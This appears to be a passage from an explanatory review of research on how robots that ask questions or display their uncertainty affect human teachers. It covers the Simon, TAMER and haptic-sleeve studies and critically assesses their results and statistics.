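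People answered 79 percent of Simon's questions in the every-turn mode and about two thirds in the others, although the researchers had expected them to answer a larger share when Simon asked fewer. The main reason was probably the quality of the questions. Simon could ask for only one piece to be changed at a time, so when a useful figure was two changes away, its first request sometimes produced a figure it already knew how to classify. Such requests made up about 26 percent of its questions in the conditional mode but only 7 percent in the every-turn mode, because fewer informative figures were left by the time Simon asked a question in the conditional mode.

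In Cakmak's data, people answered informative questions at almost the same rate in the conditional mode (about 87 percent) and the every-turn mode (84 percent). They declined more than four fifths of the uninformative questions in both modes. This is the experiment's best sign that teachers knew something about what Simon knew, but they may not have learned it from the questions. Several people responded to a request by testing Simon on the figure and found that it already knew the answer. Being able to test Simon may have helped them as much as hearing its questions.

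Cakmak and colleagues offer another possible reason for the lower response rates. A teacher with a plan may not want to interrupt it for a question that seems out of place, even if the answer would be very useful to the algorithm. They suggest that a robot might model the teacher's strategy and choose questions that fit it.

### What makes a question sound smart?

All of Simon's questions so far had asked for a label. Robots also have to learn movements, such as pouring, where there is no ready-made set of objects to ask about. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish three types of query for this purpose:

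- In a **label query**, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right.
- In a **demonstration query**, the robot moves to a starting position and asks the teacher to show it what to do from there.
- In a **feature query**, the robot asks about an aspect of the task, for example whether it can pour from different heights.

Twelve people first played the part of the learner. Each person watched two video demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as stacking paper circles like a sandwich, and questioned the experimenter before trying the task. They asked about 41 questions each, of which 82 percent were feature queries, 14 percent label queries and 4 percent demonstration queries. They may have asked for few demonstrations partly because they could replay the videos whenever they liked.

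Then 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour soda by guiding its arm through the movements. After two demonstrations of each skill, they invited Simon to ask questions, and it asked two that the researchers had written in advance. The cereal questions were label queries, the salt questions demonstration queries and the soda questions feature queries. Afterwards the participants ranked the three types:

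| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Average time for Simon to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Average time for the teacher to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

The difference in smartness was significant (p = .001), but the difference in ease was not (p = .21). People did not agree on which type was most informative for Simon (p = .94). The average answering time for feature queries is somewhat misleading, because a few people didn't understand the question and the experimenter had to repeat it. Without those cases, the average was 4.1 seconds.

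Each type of query was paired with a different skill, so some of the preference could have been for the soda task or for the particular questions. Cakmak and Thomaz also didn't measure whether the answers improved Simon's learning, so a "good" question in this study is one that people consider smart. That still matters if people ignore questions they think are pointless, as they did in the four-mode experiment. But a news release from Georgia Tech (2012) goes too far when it presents feature queries as the kind most likely to make for a "smooth and productive" relationship between people and robots, because the experiment didn't measure productivity.

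The participants' comments show how much people can read into a question. One reason they gave for ranking feature queries highest was that "Simon understands task constraints at a high level, rather than just trajectories". Simon had no such understanding, since the researchers had written its questions and had not connected them to a learning algorithm. Other participants expected too little of Simon. The researchers had told participants they could answer however they liked, but nearly all of them answered the label queries with a plain yes or no, and some explained in the questionnaire that they didn't trust Simon to understand more. One person told Simon that its way of pouring cereal was fine, and mentioned only in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box.

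## Tests by other researchers

The study of Simon's three types of question did not measure learning. Other groups have since measured how a robot's display of what it knows affects its learning, and the most recent test shows unusually clearly where the benefit comes from.

### A robot that names what it is unsure of

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and from people. The robot estimates from such demonstrations how much each of these four features matters. If the mug passes the laptop at widely varying distances, the robot can't determine whether the teacher didn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the mug level. So it looks for features with suspiciously wide variation,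 tells the teacher "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.

The wording followed a fixed template, and in this study the robot always named the right feature. Each participant also taught a robot that asked for demonstrations without explaining why, and another that first carried the mug the way it had learned so far.

The robot's explanation changed how people taught. They overwhelmingly said they had concentrated on the feature it named, and their demonstrations varied more in the features it had not mentioned. After watching the robot's own attempt, they often picked out the wrong feature.

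The effect on learning depended on how the program used the new demonstrations. It assumes that a teacher produces a demonstration τ with probability

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

Here φᵢ(τ) measures feature *i* over the demonstration, θᵢ is the feature's importance, which the robot is trying to learn, and βᵢ is the attention the teacher paid to it. If βᵢ is close to zero, the robot can learn almost nothing about θᵢ from the demonstration. For demonstrations given after the robot asks about the laptop, the program sets β high for the laptop and low for everything else. It does the reverse for the earlier ones.

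With this weighting, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot gave an explanation. In the other two conditions, where the program did not use the weighting, the reward got worse, by 0.018 when the robot gave no explanation and by 0.016 when it showed its own attempt. Without the weighting, demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the explanation's remaining advantage was not significant, so the evidence that explanations improved the demonstrations themselves is weak. Most of the gain came from discounting whatever the teacher was not attending to, which was justified only because the robot had told the teacher what to attend to.

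The explanation didn't reduce the teachers' workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it. Another five preferred to watch the robot's attempt, partly because it gave them something concrete to correct.

Teachers will also adapt to a robot that is not learning at all. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of the studies, the robot's knowledge never changed, but its scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness still led people to modify their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. The review drew on a single bibliography and isn't systematic, but three cases are enough to show that a change in teaching doesn't prove that the learner benefits.

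Researchers had already established fairly well that a robot's behaviour can change how people teach it. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) found that a robot's feedback influenced how people demonstrated movements to it. The harder question for studies in the 2010s and early 2020s was whether the learner benefited.

### Showing the teacher a guess

Sophie looked at objects before acting on them, but a robot that learns from demonstrations watches while the teacher acts. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had such a learner predict the teacher's next action and show its prediction. For example, when the teacher picks up an object to sort, the learner indicates the bin where it expects the object to go. It moves faster when it is more confident. If it gives that bin a probability of 0.8, it moves at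 80 percent of its top speed.

Online, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The learner moved to the bin it expected and announced its guess. Each person taught one of three kinds of learner, first without the display and then with it:

| What the learner started with | Teacher's final estimate of its knowledge | Examples the teacher chose | Final performance |
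|---|---|---|---|
| No preference among rules | More accurate for both rules | No clear change | No difference |
| A strong bias towards the nearest bin | No significant change | More from the outer ring | Better |
| No way to represent shape | More accurate for the outer ring | More from the outer ring, and more in total | Worse |

Everyone taught without the display first, which gave them some practice, but practice should have helped with all three learners, and performance improved with only one. The statistics are probably less reliable than they look. The performance test has 1,925 degrees of freedom, but 87 people taught only 174 sessions, so Huang and colleagues seem to have counted many moments in each session as separate observations.

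The results don't clearly show that a better mental model leads to better teaching and then to better learning. With the biased learner, performance improved although the teachers' final estimates did not become significantly more accurate. With the learner that had no initial preference, the estimates improved but performance did not. This may be because the researchers compared estimates at the end of the lesson, while a teacher needs the information during it. A teacher who sees the learner send a round object to the nearest bin can choose another example like it, even if the teacher's final estimate is no better.

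The learner that could not represent shape did worse because of how teachers responded to the display. They saw it failing on the outer ring and kept giving it outer-ring examples, which it could not learn from and which may have disturbed what it had learned about the inner ring. The teachers eventually realised that the robot couldn't learn the task, which is useful to know before putting a robot to work.

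In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues used a physical robot, a PR2, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Seventeen students taught it, and the researchers didn't explain what the gaze meant. Only nine worked it out. The others thought the robot was watching where the object came from, or nodding to show it had understood. The nine who understood gave more outer-ring examples when the robot used the gaze, and the robot learned better from them. The other eight showed neither effect, although they had the same practice. As with the two people who understood Simon's pointing, the nine may have been more attentive teachers.

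Hardly anyone noticed how fast the robot's head moved, and in the online study, varying the speed to match the robot's confidence had no significant benefit over a constant speed. But other movements do affect people's impressions of a robot. In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, an online experiment, 167 people judged a robot as it practised a physical task, which they were asked to imagine they had taught it. The researchers systematically changed how confident and eager to learn the robot appeared by varying its gaze, arm speed and pauses. Nobody actually taught the robot, so the experiment can't show whether these impressions affect teaching. The results do suggest that adjusting an arm's speed for mechanical reasons may also change how confident the robot looks.

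Huang and colleagues also cite Sophie's gaze as having sped up learning, although Thomaz reported no such comparison.

### When the best question gives the wrong impression

A robot's questions can also mislead the teacher about what the robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to put away dishes by showing its owner two ways of doing the job and asking which is better. The owner wants it to stack the dishes and to carry them close to the table. After a few answers, the robot is sure about the stacking but not about the height.

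The most informative question compares a movement that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The robot learns a lot about height from the answer, but the owner has just watched it fail to stack the dishes and reasonably concludes that it hasn't learned how. A better question would show two movements that both end with stacked dishes, one that stays low throughout and one that starts high and comes down at the end.

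To find such questions, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It works out how it would behave given what it knows, and summarises this as an average and a standard deviation for each feature. In the example, the distance between the dishes has an average of 0 and a deviation of 0, while height has an average of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.3. Call these four numbers *z*.
2. It calculates the same four numbers, (μ, σ), for the movements in each question it could ask.
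3. It estimates how well each question *Q* would convey its state, using a simple model of how people interpret questions: P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²).
4. It scores each question by adding the information it expects from the answer to λ times the probability that the person will infer its true state. It asks the question with the highest score.

Suppose the two movements have heights of 0.2 and 0.8, and unstacked dishes end up at a distance of 1. If only one movement stacks the dishes, the average and deviation of distance are both 0.5, and the exponential is about 0.61. If both movements stack them, all four numbers match the robot's state and the exponential is 1. The designer sets λ, which determines how heavily this is weighted relative to the information gained. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions increasingly serve to show what it knows.

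In a first study, ten people taught a robot arm with both kinds of question. They found the new questions easier to answer and more revealing, but gave similar ratings to what the robot had learned by the end (p = .233). The similar ratings are weak evidence that the robot learned equally well, because they are the teachers' own judgments and a small sample can easily miss a difference.

Ten more people took part in a second study. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. With the new questions, people correctly judged that it had learned where to put the cup but not which cup to take. With purely informative questions, they were unsure about everything. In another task, people could stop whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was typically ready after two to four questions. People who saw the new questions stopped after about six,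 while those who saw informative questions answered all 12 without deciding that it was ready.

This is a real saving for the teacher, and it didn't require the robot to learn faster. Many of Simon's teachers had also struggled to decide when to stop. But the samples are small, and Habibian and colleagues became more cautious about how common the problem is. In 2021 they wrote that people "often" find informative questions misleading, but in the published version of *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) they changed "often" to "may".

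### More feedback without better learning

An earlier experiment had given reason for caution about displays of uncertainty. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train a program to play Tetris. In TAMER, a person presses one key to approve of the program's last move and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict these responses and makes the move with the most favorable predicted response.

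Some trainers saw only the game. Others also saw a bar chart of either the program's score in each game so far or its uncertainty about each move. All of them could train the program as much as they liked for a week.

| | No chart | Score chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| Moves trained, compared with no chart | – | +565% | +274% |
| Feedback, compared with no chart | – | +165% | +390% |
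| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

People who saw the uncertainty gave almost five times as much feedback as those who saw no chart, and their programs played worst. Neither chart group's programs differed significantly from those trained without a chart, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing uncertainty did harm. It does show that much more feedback doesn't always bring measurable improvement.

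The way the program calculated uncertainty may be partly to blame. It compared the current situation with the three most similar ones that the trainer had already given feedback on, and combined the distances:

U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 3.2. If the trainer now presses either key, the current situation counts as one with feedback, so the three smallest distances become 0, 2 and 4. The uncertainty drops to 1.2 whether the trainer's judgement was right or wrong.

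Li and colleagues suspect that trainers began trying to shrink the uncertainty bar instead of improving the play. People who saw the uncertainty gave feedback on a wider range of board positions, including some that were probably of little use for learning. Within this group, those who gave more focused feedback trained better programs. In a later journal article, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement While Learning from Human Reward*, the researchers simulated this behaviour and found that poor feedback could reduce the uncertainty without improving performance. The simulation makes their explanation more plausible, but it can't show what the 19 trainers were trying to do.

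In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues concluded that robots that communicate their learning can improve people's teaching and increase their trust. One experiment, reported in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), used an inflatable sleeve around a robot's arm that swelled when the robot was uncertain. The researchers had left either the beginning or the end of household tasks out of the robot's training. Ten people guided the arm through these tasks, then retaught only the part where they thought the robot was unsure.

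With the sleeve, people taught for less time than when they read the uncertainty from a screen or felt it through a similar inflatable display on the table. The robot's uncertainty also fell further. But every version had a display, so the comparison shows only which kind worked best. The researchers measured improvement by this fall in uncertainty, which doesn't show whether the arm got better at the task.
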